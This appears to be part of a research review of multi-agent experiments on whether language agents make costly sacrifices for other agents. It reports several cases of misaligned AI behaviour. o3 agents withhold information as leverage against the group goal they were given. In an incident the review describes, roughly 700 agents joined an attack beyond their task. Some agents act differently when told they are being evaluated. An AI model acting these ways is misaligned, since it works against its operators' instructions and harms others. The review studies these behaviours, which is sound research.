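Among those six models, GPT-4o and o3 made the pool last longest under a king. In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, both models' kings held back early and took a large share in the last round. GPT-4o's king usually took about $15 after each peasant had taken $12, but it took about $75 in the last round. The table gives the payoffs if the peasants take $12 each and leave $84.

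| The king takes | King's payoff | Each peasant's payoff | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $21.00 | $25.00 | $120 |
| $15 | $22.25 | $21.25 | $120 |
| $24 | $23.00 | $19.00 | $120 |
| $75 | $27.25 | $6.25 | Collapsed |

Before the last round, a king that takes $24 instead of $75 gives up $4.25 and keeps a pool that can earn it about $23 in every later round. That restraint helps the peasants a great deal, but it is an investment in the king's own later harvest. One of o3's kings took just enough to leave $60, which would double to a full pool, and its stated reason was that this would earn it the most over the 12 rounds.

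GPT-4o's king held back more than this. By taking $15 rather than $24, it gave up 75 cents and the peasants gained $2.25 each, although the pool would have refilled completely either way. This could be a small act of generosity, or a way to keep the peasants cooperative, since they can see what happened in earlier rounds. In the first round of one run, GPT-4o's king took nothing and wrote that it wanted to encourage the peasants to hold back too.

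In the last round, neither kind of investment is possible. A king that took $15 instead of $75 would give up $5, and the peasants would gain $45 between them. GPT-4o's king took the $75. In the round before, it had written about keeping the pool full for the final month, but in the last round it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" and set out to maximise its own payoff. The peasants in these runs changed their reasoning in the same way. The prompts contain no instruction to maximise payoffs, so the models apparently adopted this goal because they were shown a payoff formula.

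The agents' reasoning in earlier rounds would have given a different impression. Borah had people label samples of it as prosocial or individualistic, and they labeled 90 percent of the samples from GPT-4o's king prosocial. But a selfish king has the same reason to preserve the pool as a considerate one, even if talk of preserving it for everyone sounds considerate.

The change in the last round is good evidence that these kings had held back mainly for the sake of later rounds, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to give up $5 to help the peasants. The king's prompt includes only the king's own payoff formula, not the fact that the peasants also receive a quarter of whatever the king leaves. A king could infer this from the rules, but GPT-4o's king may have taken the $75 without realising what it cost the peasants.

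## Do language agents give something up for another agent?

SovSim's kings may not have known how much their restraint was worth to the peasants. The terms of helping are clearer in four other studies of language agents. In one, the helper gives up nothing, while in another, helping can mean leaving the group for good. Agents sometimes give up part of their own work for an agent that has nothing to give back, but how often they do so depends heavily on how the prompt describes their job. They show little sign of favouring less able recipients.

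### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used a setting where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model work for an invented company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and at first each piece belongs to one agent. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes.

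A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, so it neither loses nor earns anything by sending it. Every agent is prompted to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. The best policy is therefore to ask for whatever is missing, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Agents programmed to do this finish about 204 tasks.

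Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, then repeated the test in two versions, each with half of the exchange automated. In one, the software requested every missing piece and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the software answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the 204 tasks.

| Model | Agents ask and answer | Software asks | Software answers |
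|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When every request gets an answer, o3 finishes 95 percent of the possible tasks, so it is clearly capable of the work. When o3 has to answer the requests itself, almost all work stops. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, answers requests well enough but often fails to ask for what it needs.

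Left to themselves, o3 agents answered 60 percent of requests. A task needs four pieces, so if each arrives with a probability of 0.6, all four arrive only $0.6^4$, or 13 percent, of the time. This shows how moderate withholding can hold up most of a group's work, though it doesn't predict the agents' score because they can ask again in later rounds.

The agents also wrote private notes before acting. A keyword search found that 39.3 percent of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. It found no such mentions in the notes of Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules included no market.

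A selfish agent in this group might have some reason to bargain. If the other nine only send information in exchange for something, an agent that gives its pieces away has less to trade later and may earn slightly less. But the prompt told o3 to maximise the group's revenue, which withholding never raises, so its withholding suggests that it was protecting its own earnings. When Yadav and colleagues paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. The same bonus made almost no difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

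The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Left to itself, it answered 95 percent of requests and reached half of the maximum, but it reached only 17 percent of the maximum when the software made the requests. Automatic requests probably didn't make it less willing to help. In that version, o3-mini also failed to submit about two in five of the tasks it had all the information for, so it may have coped badly with so many messages.

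### Two hundredths of a point

In Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, helping usually has a small price. The simulation contains 225 agents and a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. At every step, an agent chooses whether to stay in its block or move. Its reward depends on how full its block is. If $\rho$ is the share of places taken, each resident gets

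$$u(\rho) = \begin{cases} 2\rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - \rho & \text{if } \rho > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Every agent gets the maximum reward of 1 when each block has 25 residents. But crowding lowers the reward more slowly than emptiness does, so an agent in a slightly crowded block often has no selfish reason to move to an emptier one, even if moving would help nearly everyone else.

One DeepSeek-R1 agent could raise the city's total reward by 1.40 by moving, but its own reward would fall from 0.98 to 0.96. It moved, giving up 0.02 while the others gained 1.42 in all, 71 times as much. These numbers are consistent with a move from a block of 26 agents to a block of 23, where the 25 agents left behind would each gain 0.02 and the 23 new neighbours would each gain 0.04. An agent running on o1-mini could gain 0.02 by moving, but the others would lose 1.46. It also moved, explaining that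 it valued its personal satisfaction.

Li and colleagues classified the agents' actions by who gained and who lost. They counted an action as altruistic if it raised the city's total reward without raising the agent's own. In some runs, agents could post suggestions on a message board and like one another's posts.

| Model | Altruistic actions, no message board | With message board |
|---|---|---|
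| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 53.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages overstate how much the agents sacrificed, because they include moves that left the mover's own reward unchanged. They may also rest on very few decisions, since all of Gemini's percentages without the message board match counts out of 13. The prompts also defined a collective reward and included an instruction to consider it alongside the agent's own, so the agents didn't have to think of the common good by themselves.

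The DeepSeek-R1 agent also got its 0.02 back one step later, when the blocks had evened out and it was earning 1.00. We can't tell whether it would have reached 1.00 just as soon by staying put, so its move may have been a very small sacrifice or none at all.

Agreeing to give up 0.02 so that others gain 1.42 is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the orchard, where others gain only three times what the agent gives up. The logs contain one decision on much worse terms, in which the o1-mini agent refused to give up 0.52 so that the others would gain 0.92. Nobody tested DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini on a series of trade-offs between these two.

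Li and colleagues conclude that the models have inherent tendencies, with o3-mini among the egoists and DeepSeek-R1 among the altruists. The free-information test doesn't fit this conclusion well, because o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests and DeepSeek-R1 only 52 percent, even though neither gave anything up by answering. A model that puts the group first in one simulation may not do so in another.

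### One job in six

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave agents more to lose. They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme. They looked for *welfare regard*, a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another possible welfare subject, for its own sake. Claude acted consistently with this 38 percent of the time, and the other models did so 27 to 32 percent of the time.

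Those averages mix kind words, which require an agent to give up very little, with real concessions. Only three of the settings make an agent choose between its own work and another agent's.

In the first, two agents share two graphics processors through Slurm, a program that queues computing jobs. One agent has queued six jobs of 18 minutes each, which fill the whole booking. The other arrives with six jobs of 3 minutes each and can't finish any unless the first agent makes room. Cancelling one long job would free 18 minutes, about enough for all six short ones. Nobody can extend the booking, and both agents are prompted only to act as the situation calls for.

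The second setting involves a machine that tests software. One agent holds 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its six batches of tests. The other has 12 small batches and no capacity. If the first agent gives up 12,000 units, the other can run all 12 of its batches, and the first can still run four of its six.

In the third, one agent has a budget of $12,382 and a shopping list of six items that cost $12,245 in total. The other agent has no money and a list of eight items that cost $1,987 in total. The first agent can pay for the other agent's whole list by giving up one of its own items, the desk chairs.

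| Agent with the resources | Own computing jobs given up | Gave testing capacity | Gave money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 98% | 3.6% |

The first column shows the average share of the agent's six jobs that it gave up, and the other two show the share of sessions in which it gave anything that counted. Each row averages over recipients running on all five models.

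These are among the clearest cases of costly helping by language agents, leaving aside whether a model loses anything when its jobs go undone. In the computing setting, every job an agent released could still have finished in time. In the other two, the recipient starts with none of the shared resource, depends entirely on the other agent, and has nothing to send back. It isn't less able, though, because it also runs on a frontier model.

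The same models helped often in one setting and rarely in another. GPT-5.5 gave testing capacity in 95 percent of sessions but money in only 3 percent, although the terms were similar, at two batches for 12 in the testing setting and one item for eight in the shopping setting. The wording of the task probably explains much of this difference. The agent's instructions in the testing setting were to do what the situation called for, while in the shopping setting they were to complete its assigned purchases. In one shopping session, GPT-5.5's stated reason at every turn was that a transfer would keep it from finishing its required list.

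Cassel and colleagues directly tested how wording affects giving. Claude nearly always gave away some testing capacity when told that allocating it was part of its role, and almost never did when told that it was responsible for its own service. With a minimal description, the result was in between. An agent's generosity in these settings may therefore depend largely on what it thinks its employer wants. In the shopping setting, an agent that cared only about the department would also give, because a transfer gets the department 13 of the 14 items on the two lists, compared with six if the agent keeps its money.

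Claude gave testing capacity much less often than the other models. It may have a weaker tendency to help in this kind of case, but it also ran with a higher reasoning setting, and nobody checked how much difference that made.

In the computing setting, an agent that always gave up exactly one job would score 16.7 percent. Gemini, Kimi and Claude averaged close to that, and Grok averaged about two jobs. In one session, Grok offered to cancel four jobs so that the other agent could run its six short ones, although cancelling one would have made about enough room. Waste like this raises a score that counts what the helper gives up. Melting Pot's main score has the opposite fault, because it counts a useful gift to a stranger as a loss.

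Help also went mostly to agents that asked for it. When Grok was the agent in need in the computing setting, it asked for room in only 23 percent of sessions, while the other models asked in at least 86 percent. Agents gave up 9.9 percent of their jobs for Grok, compared with 21 to 28 percent for the others. An agent that can't explain what it needs, or doesn't think to ask, might get just as little help.

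Each of these settings tests only one amount that an agent must give up to help. To see how that amount matters, Cassel and colleagues had Claude review conversations between agents. In the conversation under review, one agent insults another while asking it for help with code. Claude can let this continue or step in, but stepping in leaves a stated number of other conversations unreviewed.

| Conversations left unreviewed | How often Claude stepped in |
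|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 68.3% |
| 30 | 48.3% |
| 60 | 35.0% |
| 100 | 28.3% |
| 200 | 18.3% |

These figures come from three of the six conversations the researchers tried. In the other three, Claude stepped in at least 80 percent of the time at every level of sacrifice.

The falling rate is sensible if some of the waiting conversations also need attention. If one in 30 does, leaving 30 unreviewed means missing one agent to help another, so indecision at that point would be reasonable. But the loss falls mainly on whoever is in those other conversations. Claude is choosing whom to help, so the table doesn't measure how much of its own work Claude would give up.

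### A place in the group

The largest sacrifice in these studies is in GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulated fishery from the previous section in which each agent needs seven tons of fish a month. Rehm also let the five agents govern themselves by proposing and voting on laws written as short Python programs. The software tests each law on a copy of the simulated world and shows the voters a summary and the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every month. Laws can limit catches, move resources between agents, or permanently remove an agent.

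Rehm varied how much fish there was. In the easiest version, as in GovSim, the group can safely catch 50 tons a month, well above the 35 it needs. In the hardest version, the lake's capacity shrinks from 100 tons to 56. A full lake then yields 28 tons a month, exactly enough for four of the five agents. Without savings, one agent has to leave or starve.

When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through 12 months without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent for groups that couldn't. In the hardest version, they got through without anyone starving in one run out of 40. They often proposed removing members but voted the proposals down. Across all three versions, laws that named someone for immediate removal passed 1.6 percent of the time.

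The one successful run in the hardest version used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent proposed a law that removed four of the five members, including itself, from the simulation, and three of those four voted for it. This was unusual. Across all the laws proposed in that version that named someone for removal, the agents named voted in favour only 6 percent of the time.

To find out what moves such votes, Rehm fixed the law and varied the circumstances. The law permanently removed one named agent, who was either the voter or another member. Eight models voted, with and without extended reasoning, at three levels of scarcity. Each ballot carried one of 11 short notes or no note, and the researcher repeated every combination five times:

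$$8 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 12 \times 5 = 5{,}760 \text{ ballots}.$$

Without a note, agents approved their own removal on 4 percent of ballots when fish were plentiful, 8 percent when there were just enough, and 34 percent when the lake couldn't feed everyone. In that last case, a one-sentence note about duty to the community raised approval to 91 percent, and one about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Each percentage is based on 80 ballots.

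Rehm's conclusion that the models have almost no stable disposition to sacrifice themselves may be slightly too strong. The two notes came close to telling the agents how to vote, so agents that followed them could simply have been obeying. The ballots without a note are more informative. On those, agents were much more willing to leave when leaving would save others, as a considerate agent would be.

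An agent also gives up less by leaving when fish are scarce. In the live runs, self-governing groups in the hardest version lasted about eight months on average, so an agent that left at the start would give up roughly eight months in the simulation. If its departure let the other four last the full 12 months, they would gain 16 months in total. When fish are plentiful, an agent that left could give up all 12 months without helping anyone. Part of the rise from 4 to 34 percent may therefore reflect voters having less to lose. The votes on the fixed law also had no consequences, because nobody carried out the results.

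The duty note raised agents' approval of their own removal by about 36 percentage points across all levels of scarcity, but raised their approval of another member's removal by only 6. The self-interest note lowered approval of their own removal by 14 points and raised approval of another member's by 13. A statement that the removed agent would not survive reduced approval of another member's removal by only 10 points, while a statement that removal required evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28.

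A vote for one's own removal isn't always a sacrifice, because some agents apparently cast it without working out that they would be the one removed. In a second experiment, Rehm took a law from an earlier run and changed when its removal clause took effect. When the ballot named someone for immediate removal, 8.3 percent of voters approved. When the same removal would happen in a later month and the ballot named nobody, 54.7 percent did. In a follow-up, naming the future victim reduced approval by 38.6 percentage points if the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was someone else.

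Even a fully informed vote to leave doesn't help a weaker agent in particular. It benefits the four who stay, who have the same abilities as the agent that leaves, need the same amount of fish and also have one vote each.

Another version of the fishery comes closer to helping the needy. Rehm gave each group a shared store of 100 tons at the start, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. In the hardest version, 11 of 40 groups got through the year without anyone starving, and 10 of those kept all five members. Poorer members could get the fish they needed to survive, but that fish came from the shared store, so no agent had to give up its own catch.

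### Who gets the help?

If agents do give things up, it matters whether they give more to those who are worse off. Cassel and colleagues varied how distressed the recipient seemed, which model it appeared to be, and how large a model it was. They studied Claude Opus 4.8 in most detail.

In the distress test, Claude was told that it had 12 minutes left and needed nearly all of that time to finish a coding task. It then saw a message from another agent working on a difficult proof. Claude could reply or carry on with its own work.

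| Distress in the message | How often Claude replied |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| Mild | 0.0% |
| Moderate | 0.7% |
| High | 94.7% |
| Extreme | 100.0% |

The moderate message said the proof wasn't "clicking" and the agent was regrouping. The high-distress message said the agent had been stuck for hours, was frustrated, and was starting to doubt it could finish. Claude almost always ignored the moderate message and almost always answered the high-distress one.

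This is the best sign in the study that Claude favours an agent in difficulty. It doesn't show that distress alone made the difference, because the messages also differed in how much help the agent seemed to need. An agent that is regrouping still has a plan, while one that has been stuck for hours may have run out of ideas. Testing a calm message from an agent that was completely stuck would help separate the effect of distress from the effect of need.

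We also don't know whether a short reply would have made Claude miss its deadline, because the test ended with its first choice. In a longer version, Claude worked on a real coding task and could read another agent's complaints on a forum. It comforted or praised the other agent in 15 percent of sessions and offered to help in only 3 percent. A single message with a choice of two buttons seems to prompt much more helping than a forum in the background of a longer task.

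The name of the other agent's model also had a large effect. Cassel and colleagues used the shopping setting again, with Claude holding the budget. The other agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and they told Claude which model it was, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not.

| Recipient's real model | Shown to Claude as | Claude gave money |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
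| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 26.3% |

Claude gave money to GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude in 51 percent of sessions, but to another copy of itself labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 percent. The recipient's real model made no significant difference. Need can't explain the gap, because the recipient had no money in any of the four cases. Perceived ability can't explain it either, because Claude rated both models at about 75 out of 100.

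Claude rarely mentioned the label when explaining its choices. When it kept the money, it usually said it was focusing on its task, and when it gave to an agent labelled Claude, it usually talked about efficiency. In a separate run with two copies of Claude, summaries of its reasoning from 10 of 40 sessions included the shared identity as a reason for giving. In one of these, Claude reasoned that copies of the same model were not really competing. If Claude sees the recipient as another part of itself, the transfer hardly counts as giving something up for another agent.

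The last test is the most directly relevant to weaker agents. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to write code for four experiments that might distress the model being studied. Two give the subject questions it can't answer and repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. In another, the user falsely promises to donate to a charity of the subject's choice. The fourth searches for the text that the subject most dislikes. The prompts named 66 different subjects, ranging from 0.27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

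Claude raised concerns more often when the subject was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that size and frequency of concern always rise together. It also took protective steps more often for larger subjects, such as refusing the request or giving the subject a way to end the session, with a correlation of 0.81. When Claude agreed to write the false promise for a model with half a billion parameters, it reasoned that lying to something so small wasn't a meaningful ethical issue.

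Claude gave smaller models less care, whereas a rule of protecting the weak would give them more, since smaller models are usually less able.

Cassel and colleagues argue that it may still be reasonable for Claude to help a small model less than a large one, because a larger model may be more likely to be capable of being benefited or harmed at all. Suppose $p$ is the probability that a subject can be harmed and $h$ is how bad the experiment would be for it if it can. The expected harm is $p \times h$. If Claude thinks a large model is ten times as likely as a small one to be capable of suffering, it should be equally concerned about both only if the small one would suffer ten times as much. On this view, Claude helps a weak agent less because it doubts that the agent can benefit, not because it neglects the agent.

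That defence is fair if size tracks the capacity for harm, but nobody knows whether it does. It also fits another of their results. They estimated each subject's ability from its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that ability didn't help predict Claude's concern once they accounted for the subject's size. So Claude doesn't seem to reward competence, but it also doesn't give extra care to the less able of two models of similar size.

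Claude also did not have to give up any of its own work to voice a concern or add a way out, so the experiment shows whom Claude thinks is worth protecting but not whom it would make a sacrifice for. The shopping setting could test this more directly by varying only the recipient's ability to manage without the money, while keeping its name and apparent size the same.

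## How can sacrifice be told apart from other causes of helpful behaviour?

Even if Claude gave more money to recipients that needed it more, we would not know why. It might care more about those recipients, but it might also have read its instructions as a request to share, or guessed that somebody was testing its kindness.

Cassel and colleagues describe a real case of this problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack that went beyond their task. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that some agents gave up their own task scores to test techniques for the others' benefit. Commentators disagree about whether this was altruism, an advance commitment of the kind decision theory can recommend, or a habit reinforced by training in groups. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have thought of the whole swarm as themselves, in which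 case they weren't helping anyone else. All of these explanations fit the record, so telling them apart would take new experiments.

### Rival explanations

| What else could explain the help | Change to the experiment | Result if that explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected repayment | Make it the final round, hide who gave, or leave the recipient unable to act | Helping stops |
| Shared or shaped reward | Train the agent without the added reward, or remove the group goal from the prompt | Helping stops |
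| Error or fixed habit | Offer gifts that benefit nobody | Giving continues |
| Imitation of human text | Change the payoffs so that the familiar answer no longer fits | The familiar answer persists |
| Instruction-following | Reword the prompt | Helping changes with the wording |
| Awareness of being tested | Tell some copies of the agent that this is a test | Those copies help more |
| Favouring its own kind | Relabel the recipient | Helping follows the label |

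A final round removes any hope of later repayment, and SovSim's kings stopped holding back when they reached one. But language models' training text also includes accounts of people defecting in the last round. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32 percent of final rounds. A drop in helping at the end may therefore partly reflect a pattern learned from training text. It is safer to rule out repayment by using a recipient that can't act at all and telling the helper so.

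Testers can also ask an agent how much it expects to get back. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with a trust game in which a player can send up to $10. OLMo models trained to be prosocial sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 on average, while those trained to be antisocial sent $1.10. The prosocial models expected slightly less back if they sent everything ($12.60 compared with $13.20), so expected repayment doesn't explain their larger transfers. However, both forecasts were above $10, so a selfish player that trusted its own forecast would have sent the full amount. A model's stated expectations may therefore have little to do with its behaviour.

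Making a recipient anonymous requires giving it a new handle as well as hiding its group label. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them share points for ten rounds. When Chen then hid the group names, agents still favoured members of their own group because they recognised individuals by their handles.

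Chen's study also shows why a test should make giving costly. When agents divided ten points between two others and could keep none, a member of the agent's own group received about 6 extra points because of the group label alone (the median across the twelve models that showed this effect). When agents could keep points for themselves, the advantage fell to about 2. Many earlier tests of group favouritism in language models did not make giving costly.

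An agent can also look generous or fair because it gives the same answer to everything. When Chen's agents had played the earlier rounds themselves, GPT-6-Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. It responded strongly to a scripted history of polarised groups, though, so the habit wasn't completely fixed. Bin Tareaf found a more extreme case in the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it would have received 40 by refusing. If "yes" had meant giving points away, this model would have looked very generous. Tests in which an agent can give something up without benefiting anyone would expose both this kind of habit and careless mistakes.

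Testers can also use the same ultimatum game to detect imitation. When refusing pays 40 points, a player who wants points should reject any lower offer. Of Bin Tareaf's twelve models, only R1-Distill, the one trained to reason, did this reliably. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, roughly where people start accepting offers when refusing pays nothing. In a dictator game, the familiar answer is an equal split, so a tester should include exchange rates at which splitting the points equally leaves the players with very different amounts.

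Small changes to a prompt can affect behaviour as much as the payoffs do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game. It gave away 49.1 percent of its money when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1 percent when one word was changed to describe it as selfish. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The usual wording of these games also tends to present giving as good, so *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) replaced prosocial verbs and motivational descriptions with more neutral ones. A tester should do the same and report how much the results change.

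To look for causes inside the model, Zhang and colleagues also compared its internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts, then used the difference to push that activity in either direction. With a neutral prompt, the push towards generosity raised Llama's investment in a trust game from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of its money, and the opposite push lowered it to 2.8 percent. Neither push noticeably changed its answers to three reasoning puzzles. These results make it less likely that the model's giving comes from a script for one famous game. But the difference came from prompts telling the model to be generous or selfish, so it may reflect the role the model is playing rather than any concern for the recipient.

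Without intervention, Llama gave away 46.4 percent of its money in the dictator game, where the recipient could not repay it, and invested much less in the trust game, where the recipient could. The prospect of repayment is therefore unlikely to explain its giving in the dictator game, but a habit of splitting money evenly is still a good explanation.

The evidence on test awareness is mixed, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Cassel and colleagues' agents mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1 percent of transcripts, but an agent may suspect a test without saying so. In the Donation Bet task from *Value Leakage* (2026), a note telling models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. The models therefore probably hadn't assumed they were being tested before they read the note. A note that makes no difference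 is harder to interpret, since the agent may not care about tests or may have suspected one all along. Suspicion may also depend on the character a model is playing. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character that suspected a test most openly was one written to be wary of exploitation.

### Who bears the cost?

A reinforcement learning agent gives up the reward it was trained to pursue. A language agent in a dictator game gives up points that exist only in its prompt, and in a job queue it gives up progress on a task that belongs to its *operator*, the person or company that deployed it.

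These losses are arguably sacrifices too. The behavioural definition allows losses in any unit, and an apple in a grid world is no more real than a point in a prompt. Points also affect what language agents do. With no history to go on, most of Chen's agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, which they would have no reason to do if they were indifferent to points. Developers also train agents to finish tasks, so abandoning a job is quite like leaving an apple unpicked in a grid world.

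The argument against calling a language model's giving a sacrifice is that its points are never exchanged for money. Andreoni and Miller's students went home with less money when they gave, but a language model ends the experiment the same whether or not it gives. When the resources are real, they usually belong to somebody else. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) considers a language model that plays the dictator game on a person's behalf, so any money it gives away is that person's. We wouldn't normally say that an employee who gives away the company's stock has made a sacrifice, although the employee might be risking their job.

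I would call the first kind costly helping "in points", provided the agent tries to get points when nobody else is affected. For work done on someone's behalf, the tester should record the agent's task, the operator's interests and the recipient's gain separately, because an action can help one and hurt another. In Cassel and colleagues' shopping test, for instance, a gift set back the agent's assigned task but served the department.

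### Does human behaviour help to interpret the results?

If language agents behaved much as people do, what psychologists know about human giving might help explain why agents give. Even then, the motive would be uncertain. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that people's giving in the dictator game may reflect altruism, fairness norms or concern for self-image.

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf compared twelve models with published human results. A model counted as a match only if the 90 percent confidence interval for its average fell within a preset margin of the human average.

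| Behaviour | Human result | Margin | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator giving | 28% of the money | ±5 points | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum offers | 40% of the money | ±5 points | 1 of 12 |
| Public-goods contributions, first round | 50% | ±10 points | 8 of 11 |
| Public-goods contributions, last round | 15% | ±10 points | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | within the range | 0 of 12 |

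In a *public-goods game*, players put money into a pot, which grows and is then split equally among all players. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but seven of the eleven models contributed more. So a model that initially contributes about as much as people do may be doing something quite different.

If a model doesn't match people's behaviour, we can't assume a human motive behind a gift that looks like a human one. The model may still be concerned for others, since it could also miss the human average by being more generous. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may behave differently. The human results also come mostly from students in Europe, North America and Israel.

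*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of weaker agents, because it gave players unequal amounts of money. Groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents played a single round of a public-goods game in which the pot was multiplied by 1.6. Players could see everyone's starting amount.

| Starting money | Share contributed among equals | Share contributed when players had $20, $50 and $80 |
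|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 35% |
| $50 | 48% | 42% |
| $80 | 63% | 44% |

In the unequal game, the richest agent contributed about $35. Each dollar it put in returned 53 cents to every player, so it gave up about $16 and each of the two poorer agents gained about $19. By the behavioural definition, this is costly helping of agents with fewer resources. Yet the richest agent gave a smaller share of its money when the others were poorer, the opposite of what we would expect if it were especially concerned for them. It may have expected them to contribute less and adjusted its own contribution. Rich players also contributed less in unequal groups in a 2016 human experiment, and Sreedhar and colleagues count this as a successful replication. The result comes from only a handful of runs, and the richest agent could not help the poorest one in particular.

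### Inferring how much an agent cares

A tester can estimate how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards instead of counting gifts. Villin and Dimitrakakis do this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. In their model, agent $i$ pursues its own reward, $r_i$, plus the others' average reward multiplied by its altruism, $\lambda_i$. If $\lambda_i$ is negative, the agent's objective increases as the others' average reward falls.

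This is difficult because $r_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are both unknown. Suppose chef A keeps passing onions to chef B. A may want B to succeed, or may simply like passing onions. If we then pair A with chef C, who has no use for onions, A should stop if its aim was to help and carry on if it just likes passing them. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, if each agent plays in two groups that differ enough, its behaviour determines $\lambda_i$ exactly. The proof assumes that agents choose better actions more often, according to a specific formula, and that the tester knows how consistently they do so.

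In practice the tester has only a limited record of play. Their main method first estimates each agent's policy from that record. It then looks for values of $r_i$ and $\lambda_i$ that would make the policy nearly the best response to what the others are doing. In randomly generated three-player games, its average error in $\lambda$ was 0.024 when it saw agents in four different groups, on a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing. With the same amount of data from a single group, the error was 0.352. (A second method did nearly as well with one group in these games, but was less reliable with four players.)

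They also tested the method in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, who worked in pairs. It estimated the chefs' altruism with an error of 0.008. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to build kitchen partners with any chosen level of altruism, and these partners helped the chefs almost as well as partners given the true rewards. An earlier method inferred the chefs' rewards incorrectly, and its partners sometimes became less useful as the researchers raised their intended altruism.

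These are good results, but the simulated agents fitted the method's assumptions. Each agent knew what the others wanted and had a single $\lambda$ that applied to everyone it met. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume a single $\lambda$ to keep the model simple and note that this assumption could be relaxed.

For our purposes, we can't assume that an agent gives every partner's reward the same weight $\lambda$, because that rules out special concern for the weak. Suppose an agent values a weak partner's reward at 0.8 of its own and a strong partner's at 0.2. If the tester sees it equally often with both, a single $\lambda$ may come out near 0.5, the same as for an agent that values both at 0.5. People don't seem to have a single weight either. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) analyses data from 96 people, who were on average altruistic when they were ahead of the other person and about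 equally spiteful when they were behind, so a single weight could make them look indifferent to others.

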